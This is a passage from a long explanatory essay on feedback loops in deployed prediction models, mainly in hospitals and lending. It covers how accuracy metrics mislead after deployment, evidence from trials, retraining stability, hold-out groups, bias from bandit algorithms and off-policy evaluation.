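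Harmful self-fulfilling models arose in simulations with ordinary treatment effects and without large differences between patient groups in how well treatment worked. In some cases, the AUROC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse.

### Calibration that stays good

Calibration is the other common measure of accuracy. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted risk of 22%, 22% have the outcome, and likewise for every other predicted risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated on old records and still calibrated a year after launch has changed no outcomes, though its continued calibration may seem reassuring.

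The proof comes down to one line. For each group of patients,

change in outcome rate = (change in the share treated) × (effect of treatment).

For the flagged sepsis patients, the product is 1 × −10 percentage points, which is the gap between predictions and records described in the first section. The model stays calibrated only if the product is zero for every group, meaning that either the model didn't change who got treated or it changed treatment only where treatment has no effect.

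Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model isn't useful for treatment decisions, which is a bit too strong. If the cancer centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, who gain nothing from it, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 50 patients would have avoided the side effects. The theorem and the definition of harm cover only the predicted outcome, so they leave out this benefit.

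### How much depends on the simple setting

Real models use dozens of features, and real doctors have usually treated some patients of every kind, so the table doesn't hold in practice. If doctors used to treat half of each group, a new threshold gives treatment to some patients and takes it away from others. The AUROC then reflects both changes, and its rise or fall no longer shows whether patients gained overall. A change in the mix of patients or a new drug can also change the AUROC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to find out afterwards whether a hospital that skipped proper testing did harm, and don't recommend it for checking new models.

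The calibration result also weakens when the model has many features, because different kinds of patients can share a 22% score. If treatment lowers the risk to 12% for half of them and raises it to 32% for the other half, the average is still 22%. The model stays calibrated even though its use has helped some patients and harmed others.

The warning that a rising AUROC can accompany harm doesn't depend on the simple setting. One realistic counterexample is enough to show it, and adding features doesn't remove that counterexample. If anything, accuracy figures are harder to rely on in more complex cases, because the table that lets readers interpret them applies only to the simple setting.

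A certifier cannot treat accuracy after deployment as a measure of safety. AUROC can rise from 0.60 to 0.71 under a policy that saves patients or one that kills them. Comparing models by AUROC can also mislead when a hospital can treat only a few patients, because AUROC measures how well a model ranks all patients, while the hospital acts only on those ranked highest. In a case study in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), a model with an AUROC of 0.806 outperformed one with 0.826 by 13% on average when treatment capacity was low. A certifier needs to know how patients fare with the model compared with how they would have fared without it.

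### Trials of prediction models

The most direct way to find out is a randomized trial, preferably one that assigns whole wards or hospitals instead of single patients (a cluster-randomized trial). If the trial assigns single patients, a doctor who sees scores for half of them may start to treat the other half differently too.

Such trials have shown that an accurate score can fail to help. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of PRISM, a score that estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. The trial covered 230,099 patients of 32 general practices in Wales. All the practices started without PRISM and got it in random order, which let the researchers separate its effect from seasonal and long-term trends.

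PRISM ranked patients well. Before the practices had the software, the 0.5% of patients with the highest scores averaged about 3.5 emergency admissions a year, compared with 0.06 for the 80% with the lowest scores. Doctors were meant to use the scores to prevent admissions, but emergency admissions rose by 1%, time in hospital by 3%, and costs by £76 per patient per year. In questionnaires answered by fewer than half of those asked, patients reported slightly better physical health but slightly lower satisfaction. Snooks and colleagues found no evidence of benefit.

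The score may not have caused the result. Practices logged in to the software only eight times on average, mostly to print lists for a payment scheme that required them to review high-risk patients. That requirement began when they got the software, so the trial measured their combined effect. But practices would have used the score the same way outside a trial, and no accuracy test would have predicted the result.

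*Predicting Patient Deterioration* summarizes a similarly disappointing trial with 19,116 patients at a US hospital. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, meaning they rarely flagged patients who went on to do well. But sending the alerts to the nurse manager in real time didn't improve either outcome.

Other trials have gone much better. CONCERN is an early-warning system that uses nurses' notes and the pattern of their checks on a patient. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports on a year-long trial in 74 clinical units with 60,893 hospital stays. The risk of death was 35.6% lower with the system, and stays were 11.2% shorter. Liu, on the medical site JournalFeed, gives a 95% confidence interval that corresponds to a reduction in risk of 22% to 47%. CONCERN could easily have its own feedback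 loop, since an alert may lead nurses to check a patient more often, which may raise the next score. That would make its accuracy hard to interpret, but the comparison of deaths would still be valid.

Sepsis alerts have weaker evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the Bayesian Health study from the first section at serious risk of bias, because how fast doctors acted on an alert probably depended on staffing and on how ill the patient looked, which also affect survival. The New Jersey figures compare deaths before and after a change, and other things may have improved at the same time.

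Trials are also too slow for models that keep changing. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) try to use an old trial to set limits on the outcomes a new model would achieve. They run the new model on the trial's patients and check which of its predictions would have been correct. Their main assumption is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. The old outcome is then a lower limit where the new model is right and the old one was wrong, and an upper limit where the reverse is true. They also assume that staff rely more on a model that performs better, which helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong.

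One test of the method used data on bail decisions and simulated how judges and defendants would behave. On a scale from 0 to 1, the true average outcome under a retrained model was 0.728, and the method gave a range of 0.616 to 0.737. An earlier method's range was three times as wide. When the new version of the model raised alerts for 80% of defendants, compared with 28% in the simulated trial, the width of the range grew to 0.33, so the method works best for small updates.

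Data from the trial can disprove the main assumption, for instance if patients did better on average where a model was wrong, but can't confirm it for future models. A more serious limit is that the method assumes a prediction can't change the correct answer. That is reasonable for a model that looks for pneumonia on an X-ray, because the patient either has it or doesn't. It fails for a model that predicts sepsis in the next 24 hours, because the prediction may prompt doctors to give antibiotics that prevent it. The method doesn't cover the predictions this section is about.

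### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

The cancer centre needed to know how much longer patients would live with radiotherapy, but it asked only how long they would live. Prediction under intervention can provide the missing comparison. *Prediction Under Interventions* (Keogh and Van Geloven, 2024) defines it as estimating a person's risk if they followed a particular treatment strategy. For a patient with a fast-growing tumour, such a model would predict 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without. For a patient with a slow-growing tumour, it would predict 60% either way, so the centre could see that radiotherapy would improve survival only for the first patient.

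These figures also stay correct when the treatment policy changes. If the centre stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, 20% of them survive, as the model predicted for untreated patients. Self-fulfilling and self-defeating effects that work through the treatment no longer distort the predictions, provided that the model covers every treatment that staff might change in response to a prediction.

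A model that predicts a patient's outcome both with and without treatment is hard to build and check, because each patient experiences only one of the two. A randomized trial of the treatment solves most of this problem, since chance decides who gets treated and the two groups are otherwise alike on average. But people in trials often differ from a hospital's usual patients. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* therefore combines a trial with ordinary health records from the population where doctors will use the model.

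Without a trial, researchers have to assume that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics would have fared equally well under the same treatment. *Healthcare applications of 0-1 neural networks in prescriptive problems with observational data* states this assumption formally as conditional exchangeability: given the characteristics *X*, the potential outcome *Y*(*t*) is independent of the treatment the patient actually got. The assumption is false if doctors avoid giving radiotherapy to patients who look frail and the records don't mention frailty. The treated patients would have lived longer than the untreated ones anyway, so the model overestimates the benefit of radiotherapy, and adding more records that omit frailty doesn't correct the error.

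Nobody can verify this assumption from the records alone. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of heart disease risk in New Zealand primary care, found varying results and recommends comparing estimates from different methods. This comparison is sensible, but methods that share a false assumption can give the same wrong answer.

### Measuring accuracy when treatment follows

A hospital sometimes wants to know how well a model predicts what would happen without treatment, for example to choose between two scores. Including the patients it treated distorts the answer, but so does leaving them out, because they were usually the ones at highest risk.

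In a randomized trial of the treatment, the untreated group gives an unbiased answer, but this wastes the data on everyone else. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, developed a way to use both groups. They estimate what the treated patients' outcomes would have been without treatment, in two ways, and average the resulting AUROCs:

1. The first ignores what happened to the treated patients and uses the untreated group to estimate each one's risk. A patient with an estimated 30% risk counts as 0.3 of a case and 0.7 of a non-case.
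2. The second starts from what happened and removes the estimated effect of treatment. If treatment lowered a patient's risk by ten percentage points and the outcome didn't occur, the patient counts as 0.1 of a case and 0.9 of a non-case.

They then combine this average with the AUROC from the untreated group.

In a trial at Michigan Medicine, a US hospital system, some of the 1,518 discharged patients got check-in phone calls and the rest didn't. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer score from the software company Epic predicted readmission better than the score it already used. Applied to this trial, the new method needed 200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the newer score's advantage, while the standard method needed more than 1,000.

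This is a large reduction, but averaging the AUROCs of the treated and untreated groups also cut the number to about 500, even though that method is biased. A method can thus detect an advantage sooner without being more accurate. Better evidence comes from a second dataset, on antibiotic resistance, where the team knew the outcome under both treatments. There the new method ranked models better than the standard one in samples of up to 1,000 patients, while simple averaging ranked them worse. The new method still needs random assignment and good estimates of the risks and treatment effects. It also measures only the accuracy of the score, not whether patients benefit when the hospital uses the score to decide whom to call, and the PRISM trial shows that they may not.

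Random assignment matters even more once a model's predictions determine treatment. If the cancer centre follows its threshold strictly, no patient with a fast-growing tumour gets radiotherapy, so the new records can't show how it would have affected them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that researchers may be able to identify patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Those patients' records include the missing outcomes, but doctors probably made exceptions for people who seemed stronger than expected from their records.

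Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if a model always gives the same prediction for the same characteristics, the records can't, in general, separate the effect of the prediction from that of the characteristics. A bank that charges every applicant with a certain profile 15% interest can't tell how much of these applicants' default rate comes from the profile and how much from the interest. The bank can separate the two if it adds some randomness to its predictions. It may also be able to if its predictions fall into a few levels, such as three risk classes, because applicants just above and just below a boundary are nearly alike but pay different rates. Either way, it must have recorded the prediction it used for each applicant.

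## What repeated retraining does to a model

The retrained sepsis model from the first section stops flagging patients whose early antibiotics had cut their risk from 22% to 12%. Without the flag, their risk returns to 22%, so the next version flags them again. If nothing else changes, the hospital switches between the two models forever. Each version fits the records that the hospital trained it on but is wrong about the patients who arrive next.

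Doctors often respond more gradually, giving more care to patients with higher scores. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of a complication without extra care, and the extra care lowers this risk by half the predicted value. The hospital trains its first model on records from before anyone saw a score, so the model predicts 40%. The extra care then lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, so 20% of patients have the complication and the retrained model predicts 20%. Doctors then give half as much extra care, and the rate rises to 30%. The table continues the sequence and adds a second hospital, where care lowers the risk by 1.2 times the predicted value, though never below zero.

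| Version | Prediction (response 0.5) | Complications while in use | Prediction (response 1.2) | Complications while in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 27.5% | 0% | 40% |
| Long run | 26.7% | 26.7% | never settles | never settles |

The first hospital's predictions settle at 26.7%, because 40 minus half of 26.7 is 26.7. This model is accurate for patients as the hospital now treats them, so it would pass an approval test on recent records. But the model and the recent records no longer show that the risk without extra care is 40%, and a doctor who takes 27% to be that risk will do too little. Retraining removed a 20-point error from the predictions, but about 27 in 100 patients now have the complication, up from 20 with the first version.

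### The formal model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave this problem its standard mathematical form. In it, θ stands for a model's parameters, and the distribution map D(·) gives the distribution D(θ) of cases and outcomes that results from deploying the model. At the first hospital, θ is just the predicted risk, and D(θ) is a population in which a share 0.4 − 0.5θ of patients have the complication. The map can also cover changes in the cases themselves, such as when loan applicants close credit lines to improve their scores.

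A loss function ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. A common choice is the squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for a complication and 0 for none. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that result from its own use:

PR(θ) = E<sub>Z∼D(θ)</sub>[ℓ(Z; θ)],

where Z is a case together with its outcome. Since θ appears twice, a change to the model changes both the predictions and the data. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

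- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining it gives the same model back.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data that it produces itself.

At the first hospital, the stable prediction is 26.7% and the optimal prediction is 32.5%, even though only about 24% of patients have the complication when the model predicts 32.5%. Exaggerating the risk prompts more care, so fewer patients have the complication, which makes their outcomes easier to predict.

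"Optimal" refers only to the loss. The optimal model happens to favour the patients here, but it can also harm the people it makes predictions about. Suppose a bank charges more interest when it predicts more risk, and this makes the default rate equal to 40% plus half the predicted risk. The optimal model then predicts that everyone will default, and 90% of borrowers do. Its predictions have the smallest squared gap from the outcomes, but that measure doesn't count the harm to borrowers.

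A certifier can check stability but usually not optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is a property of a single model, which a certifier can test by deploying the model, collecting the outcomes, retraining, and seeing whether the same model comes back. To show that a model is optimal, the certifier would have to know how every other possible model would perform on the data that it would produce. Unfortunately, the 27% model passes the stability test.

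### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1.

The three quantities are:

- ε, the sensitivity: how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The shift is measured in "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of earth.
- β, the smoothness constant: how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
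- γ, the curvature: how sharply the loss bends upwards around its lowest point.

A change in the model moves the data by at most ε times as much, and the shift in the data moves the next model by at most β/γ times as much. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the squared gap, β and γ are both 2, so this factor is ε. With a response of ε = 0.5, the distance halves with each retraining, from 13.3 points to 6.7, 3.3 and 1.7. A response of 1.2 violates the condition that the factor be less than 1.

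The condition can't be relaxed in general. For each of its assumptions, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which retraining never settles once that assumption fails. In one case, the loss has no curvature, and retraining never settles however weak the response. Thresholds also break the condition. With the sepsis alarm set at 15%, moving a score from 14.9% to 15.1% changes the treatment of a whole group, so the sensitivity has no upper limit. Retraining may still settle, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. For example, if antibiotics lowered the risk of sepsis only from 22% to 18%, the retrained model would keep flagging these patients and its prediction would stay at 18%.

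Certifying a retraining scheme based on this condition would be difficult. The sensitivity depends on doctors, patients and treatments, and nobody knows it before trying several models. When each round brings only a limited sample, the sensitivity must be half as large, and the model is guaranteed only to get close to the stable one. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it doesn't account for new drugs, new kinds of patients or doctors who gradually lose trust in the alerts.

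### Evidence from intensive care and from Scotland

Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, estimated the damage using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They simulated the use of the models, varying how often doctors followed a model and how well their response worked. They set the mortality models to catch 90% of deaths (90% sensitivity) and measured specificity, the share of survivors that a model correctly leaves unflagged.

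Retraining a mortality model once, after it had been in use, cut its specificity by 9% to 39%. This is probably because patients the first model helped to save had dangerous readings but were recorded as survivors. The new model therefore rates such readings as less dangerous and has to flag many more people to catch 90% of deaths.

In a second scenario, the hospital built its first mortality model, with no retraining, after it had started using a model for acute kidney injury. The mortality model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower as a result. In the third scenario, the hospital used both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Evidence about one model can therefore go out of date because a hospital installs a different one.

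The ranges are wide because hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a model or how well their response will work. The simulation covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data. Within those limits, Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that preserved performance in every setting.

Records from working systems are harder to interpret. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a readmission score at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for just over four years. In the final year, readmissions may have started to fall relative to the predictions. This could mean that the hospital was preventing readmissions or that the score was becoming inaccurate. Retraining would fix an inaccurate score, but if the hospital was preventing readmissions, retraining would hide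 the risk that its care was reducing. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, notes that the literature offers little guidance on how best to update a model.

The developers of SPARRA, a national score in Scotland, have since had to make this choice. SPARRA predicts a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Public Health Scotland, a government agency, calculates it every month for almost the whole population, and general practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built version 4 from records of 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018, when GPs could already act on version 3, which dates from 2012. If GPs had prevented admissions among people with a certain risk factor, version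 4 would underestimate the risk from that factor. GPs who relied on version 4 might then stop giving the care that had prevented those admissions.

In theory, a GP could act on the version 3 score, then check version 4, which predicts the remaining risk, and act again. Liley and colleagues considered this impractical and proposed showing GPs only the higher of the two scores. This made the predictions slightly less accurate but avoided the dangerous error of underestimating someone's risk.

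Taking the higher score is sensible for one update, but it would work badly as a permanent rule. If a new drug halved a group's risk, GPs would still see the old, higher score. After several updates, a patient's score would be the highest that any version had given, so too many people would appear to be at high risk.

The size of the problem in Scotland is unknown because GPs everywhere can see the score, leaving no comparison group. It may be small, since practices in the Welsh trial of PRISM, a similar score, hardly opened the software. Version 4 did improve on version 3. The 50,000 people it rated highest included about 4,000 more who were later admitted than version 3's top 50,000 did.

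Liley and colleagues also found that a model trained once, on data up to May 2014, predicted admissions just as well in tests over the next three years. If a model stays this accurate, the simplest protection against bad retraining is to retrain rarely.

### Retraining when refused applicants leave no data

Lenders that retrain their models face the problems described in both previous sections. Their models can change who repays, and the lenders learn the outcomes only of the people they accept. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* shows that missing outcomes can ruin retraining even when the model doesn't influence anyone's behaviour.

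In one example, 90% of a lender's applicants are type A and 10% are type B, and all of them would repay. The model has only one parameter, so it can't raise one type's score without lowering the other's by the same amount. If the lender saw all outcomes, retraining would give both types a neutral score. But suppose the lender starts by accepting only type B. It sees that all of them repay, so retraining raises type B's score as far as the parameter allows and lowers type A's to the minimum. The lender then refuses type A with the most confidence the model allows, even though it has no data on whether those applicants would repay.

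The proposed remedy assigns each refused applicant a range for the probability of repayment, then trains the model against the worst case within these ranges. The ranges come from similar applicants who were accepted, on the assumption that similar applicants have similar probabilities of repayment. They can only get narrower as later models accept new kinds of applicants.

The model may never settle completely, but the method keeps it within a fixed distance of the stable model. If each retraining introduces an error of up to κ, the final distance is at most κ/(1 − η), where η is the quantity εβ/γ from above. The errors can build up to twice κ when η is 0.5 and to ten times κ when η is 0.9. In a simulation with 400 rounds of lending, the method came close to the results of a lender that saw every outcome, and it came closer to the stable model than the alternatives did.

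This guarantee depends on knowing how fast the probability of repayment can change between similar applicants. A lender with a strict cut-off can't learn this from the applicants it accepts. A 50% error in this rate hardly affected the loss in the simulation, but a real lender can't run that check without knowing whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. One of the additional experiments estimated the rate from a small group of applicants accepted at random, so the method reduces the need for random acceptance but doesn't eliminate it.

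### What survives strong feedback

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when a model has a large influence on outcomes. The average outcome in Hardt's basic setting is

αf\* + βh,

where h is the deployed model's prediction and f\* is the "stable signal", the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. (This β is the strength of the feedback, not the smoothness constant.) At the hospitals in the table, αf\* is 40% and β is −0.5 or −1.2.

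Regularization, a penalty on large predictions, can make retraining settle even when the feedback is strong. A penalty of strength δ divides each new prediction by 1 + δ, so the predictions converge whenever the size of β is below 1 + δ. With δ = 0.5, the second hospital's score stops swinging between 0 and 40% and settles at 14.8%. That is lower than both the 22% of its patients who then have the complication and the 40% who would have it without extra care.

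Repeated retraining can still rank cases correctly even when it distorts the predicted values. Hardt gives the example of a website where clicks depend 90% on an item's prominence on the site and 10% on its quality. If the site rescales the predictions to the same overall size after each retraining, the ranking still converges to the order of quality. A measure of the remaining error shrinks by at least 10% per round, so it falls to a tenth of its initial value within 22 rounds.

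In medicine, retraining can even change how patients rank by risk, because treatment works better for some than for others. Hardt's formula divides each group's untreated risk by 1 − β, using that group's own β. Suppose group A has an untreated risk of 40% and responds strongly to treatment (β = −0.9), while group B has an untreated risk of 30% and responds weakly (β = −0.2). With retraining, the predicted risks settle at 21% for A and 25% for B. A hospital with limited capacity would then give priority to B, although A has the higher untreated risk and benefits more from care.

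Hardt also shows how to recover the hidden untreated risk from three successive models. The first hospital's predictions were 40%, 20% and 30%. The second change (+10 points) divided by the first (−20 points) gives β = −0.5. The untreated risk is then the second prediction minus β times the first, or 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40%.

This calculation works only if the untreated risk and the response stay the same between updates. If the untreated risk rises to 45% before the third model, that model predicts 35% and the calculation gives an untreated risk of 50%. A hospital usually retrains because it suspects that risks have changed, and the calculation fails if they have. The calculation is better suited to diagnosing past updates from a period when little else changed.

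### Keeping some patients outside the model's influence

The most direct remedy is a hold-out group, a random set of patients for whom nobody sees a score and whose records the hospital uses to train the next version. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) stress in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace this group, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

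The best size for the group balances two costs. A patient without a score loses its benefit, but a small group gives everyone else a less accurate model. If *N* is the number of patients and *n* the size of the group, the total cost is

*k*<sub>1</sub>*n* + *k*<sub>2</sub>(*n*)(*N* − *n*),

where *k*<sub>1</sub> is the average cost per patient without a score and *k*<sub>2</sub>(*n*) the cost per patient with a score trained on *n* people. Suppose that going without a score causes one extra admission per 100 patients, and that a score trained on *n* people causes 10/*n* extra admissions per patient compared with a perfect one. For a million patients, the best group has about 32,000 people, or 3%. The total is then about 620 extra admissions, split almost evenly between the group and everyone else, compared with 10,000 if nobody had a score.

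Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the loss from ordinary retraining, or from never updating, grows at least in proportion to the number of patients, *N*. With a hold-out group and sufficiently frequent updates, it can grow as slowly as *N*<sup>2/3</sup>, so a population 1,000 times larger has only 100 times the loss. The proof assumes that risks keep drifting and that a more accurate score always helps patients more. The PRISM trial gives reason to doubt the second assumption.

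The ethical objection to hold-out sets is that doctors would withhold useful information from some patients for the benefit of others. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) examine it in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. In an ordinary trial, doctors don't know which treatment is better, which helps justify assigning patients at random. A hospital that already knows its score works can't use that justification. Asking for consent creates another problem, because volunteers differ from other patients and a model trained on them may be wrong for everyone else.

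Chislett and colleagues reply that every option harms someone. Without a hold-out group, retraining can make the score worse for the whole population, and that harm lasts as long as the hospital uses the score. Patients in the hold-out group still see a doctor and can get every treatment. They consider a hold-out group defensible for SPARRA, where the harm from a missing score is probably small and not immediate. For the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its warnings every 15 minutes, they call a hold-out group a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent.

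The case for hold-out groups comes largely from one circle of researchers, since Aslett and Liley worked on the Scottish score and on both of these papers. Still, the reply is convincing for slow, low-stakes predictions. The verdict on sepsis assumes that the alerts help, which the evidence in the previous section doesn't firmly establish. Until a trial shows a benefit, nobody knows whether patients without a score are worse off. A hospital can therefore introduce the hold-out group when it launches the score, and use the same patients both to test whether the score helps and to get clean data for the first update.

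Whole hospitals or practices can be assigned to the group that gets no score, as in a cluster-randomized trial, so that all patients in one place get the same care. But this creates differences in care between regions, and a few hospitals may not represent the country. Once the score has a clear benefit and withholding it would cause immediate harm, as it could with sepsis, the hospital has to get its data another way.

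### Records of use and data from elsewhere

Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when they use a model. A useful record would include the score, whether anyone looked at it, and what staff did next. Keeping such records has fewer drawbacks than withholding scores, and it makes it possible to estimate what would have happened without the model.

Recording how doctors use a model's scores is worth doing everywhere, but it isn't enough to certify that an update is safe. A record that a doctor saw a score of 22% and ordered antibiotics doesn't show whether the doctor would have ordered them anyway. Chislett and colleagues add that causal methods need a record of every intervention and every relevant patient characteristic, and they argue that no part of the health system collects data this complete.

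Another option is to keep adding data that the model has not influenced. Hardt analyses this for language models, which developers may train partly on text that earlier models wrote. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the previous model and the rest is real text, each round multiplies the model's deviation from the real text by λ. Even with only 10% real text, the deviation falls to a tenth of its original size in about 22 rounds.

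Developers who keep all the old generated text lose most of this advantage. If 10% of each addition is real, ten times as many rounds reduce the deviation by only about a fifth in the long run. With no new real text, the model in Hardt's analysis doesn't change, so its initial errors remain. The analysis assumes unlimited data in every round. With finite samples, training on generated text can also make a model lose rare words and facts, an effect researchers call model collapse.

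For a sepsis model, records from hospitals that don't use the model serve the same purpose as fresh real text. A maker that introduces its product in stages can collect these records from hospitals still waiting for it, without taking away anything they already have. Their patients and laboratories may differ from those elsewhere, so the maker has to check that the data also apply there. The supply of records shrinks as more hospitals adopt the product.

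## Measuring performance from data the learner chose

A hospital can misjudge a treatment if the results so far decide how many more patients get it, even if the hospital records every outcome and nothing about its patients or treatments ever changes.

Suppose a hospital tries a treatment that works for half of all patients. It drops the treatment if the first patient doesn't recover, and otherwise gives it to one more patient. The recorded success rate has a 50% chance of being 0%, a 25% chance of being 50%, and a 25% chance of being 100%. The expected recorded rate is therefore 37.5%, below the true rate of 50%.

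As with the bank's ten trial loans, the hospital stops collecting data after bad luck but continues after good luck, so later data tend to correct only the good luck. If 100 hospitals followed this rule, they would treat about 150 patients and about 75 would recover, so their pooled success rate would be about 50%, which is correct. But the average of the hospitals' individual success rates would be about 37.5%, which is also the expected rate for any one hospital.

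The general formula is

bias = −Cov(*N*, *X̄*) / E[*N*],

where *N* is the number of patients who get the treatment, *X̄* is its recorded success rate, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if treatments with better records get more patients. In the example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of patients is 1.5, which gives a bias of −12.5 percentage points.

The error makes a treatment look worse than it is, so it is safe for a certifier who only wants to know whether the treatment reaches a minimum success rate. It is more dangerous when the certifier compares treatments, because if the hospital dropped the old treatment after a bad start, the new one looks better next to it than it should.

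### How large the bias is in common algorithms

A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several actions, sees only the result of the one it picked, and adjusts its later picks. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".) One of the best known is UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound". It gives each treatment a score,

recorded average + √(2 log *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of patients so far and *n* is the number who got this treatment, and picks the treatment with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for treatments that few patients have tried.

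Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, worked out how large the bias is for UCB1 and similar algorithms. If one treatment is clearly the best, its recorded average is almost unbiased. The averages of the inferior treatments are a little too low, but they are unreliable mainly because few patients got those treatments. The bias matters most when two or more treatments are equally good, because the algorithm then favours whichever has happened to do better so far.

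For example, a hospital might test whether a treatment falls short of a required level, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the treatment is one of three equally good ones and UCB1 has assigned 1,000 patients, the chance of a false alarm is about 6.8%. With 10,000 patients it is still about 6.6%. The excess over 5% shrinks as 1/√(log *T*), where *T* is the total number of patients, so halving the excess seen at 1,000 patients would take a trillion patients.

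Ordinary 95% confidence intervals are more reliable, because the errors on the two sides roughly cancel. By the same formula, the interval lies entirely below the true value about 3.5% of the time and entirely above it about 1.5% of the time, instead of 2.5% each. These figures are approximate and assume normally distributed outcomes. More exploration reduces the bias but increases *regret*, the total loss from not always using the best treatment. Halving the bias roughly quadruples the regret.

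Thompson sampling, another popular algorithm, causes worse problems. For each treatment, it draws a random value from the range that the data so far make plausible, then picks the treatment with the highest draw. Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, simulated 10,000 runs of 10,000 patients each, with two equally good treatments. The share of patients who got the first treatment was spread almost evenly between 0 and 100% across the runs. Adding patients doesn't make this share settle, and ordinary confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should.

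Halder and colleagues correct this by spreading out the random draws more. In a simulation with four treatments, intervals designed to contain the true value at rates from 75% to 99% did so almost exactly as often as intended. They describe the drawback as modest, but their formulas suggest it would not be modest in a hospital. With that simulation's settings, about 900 of 10,000 patients would get one of the two inferior treatments, compared with about 90 under the standard algorithm.

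### Algorithms that settle on different answers

Many learning systems also use facts about each case, such as age or blood pressure, to predict the outcome of each action with a simple formula. If the formula is wrong, two runs of the same algorithm on the same population can end with opposite rules for choosing actions.

Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, give an example with LinUCB, a version of UCB that uses linear formulas. Half the cases have *x* = −4 and half have *x* = 1. Action A has an average outcome of 1/2 and action B only 1/12, whatever *x* is, so A is always better. But LinUCB models the outcome as a slope times *x*, with no constant term, so it can't represent these constant averages.

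Suppose that, by chance, the algorithm starts out using A mostly when *x* = −4 and B mostly when *x* = 1. The best-fitting slope is then about −0.12 for A and 0.07 for B. These slopes make A look better at −4 and B look better at 1, so the algorithm keeps making the same choices. If it starts the other way round, the slopes are about 0.41 for A and −0.02 for B, and it keeps using A at 1 and B at −4. Either way, about half of all cases get the worse action.

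Guo and Xu ran this 2,500 times, with 10,000 cases in each run, and the estimated slopes clustered around two separate values. A hospital that repeated such a study could therefore get the opposite treatment rule, and a larger study wouldn't prevent this. Unlike in the retraining loops of the previous section, the algorithm had no effect on the cases themselves.

One solution is to ignore the facts about each case and compare only the overall averages. This removes the wrong formula but also makes it impossible to personalize treatment. Another is to choose actions with probabilities that change smoothly with their scores, instead of always choosing the action with the highest score. In Boltzmann exploration, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(score/γ), and a higher temperature γ makes the probabilities more equal. If two actions have scores of 0.5 and −0.3, LinUCB picks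 the first almost every time, while Boltzmann exploration with γ = 1 picks it 69% of the time. Guo and Xu prove that such smooth rules settle under certain conditions, including a high enough temperature. However, these rules give many patients the treatment that looks worse.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new policy would perform from data recorded under another policy. It is attractive because nobody has to try the new policy on patients first. The standard estimate is

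*V̂* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> [π(A<sub>i</sub> | X<sub>i</sub>) / p<sub>i</sub>] Y<sub>i</sub>,

where π(A<sub>i</sub> | X<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action for patient *i*, p<sub>i</sub> is the probability with which the old policy took it, and Y<sub>i</sub> is the outcome. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight.

Suppose the old policy gave treatment A to a random 20% of 1,000 patients, and 120 of those 200 recovered. The new policy would give A to everyone. Each patient who got A has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and everyone else has a weight of zero. The estimated recovery rate under the new policy is 5 × 120 / 1,000 = 60%. Lenders can reweight accepted applicants in the same way, counting an accepted applicant who had a 25% chance of acceptance as four applicants.

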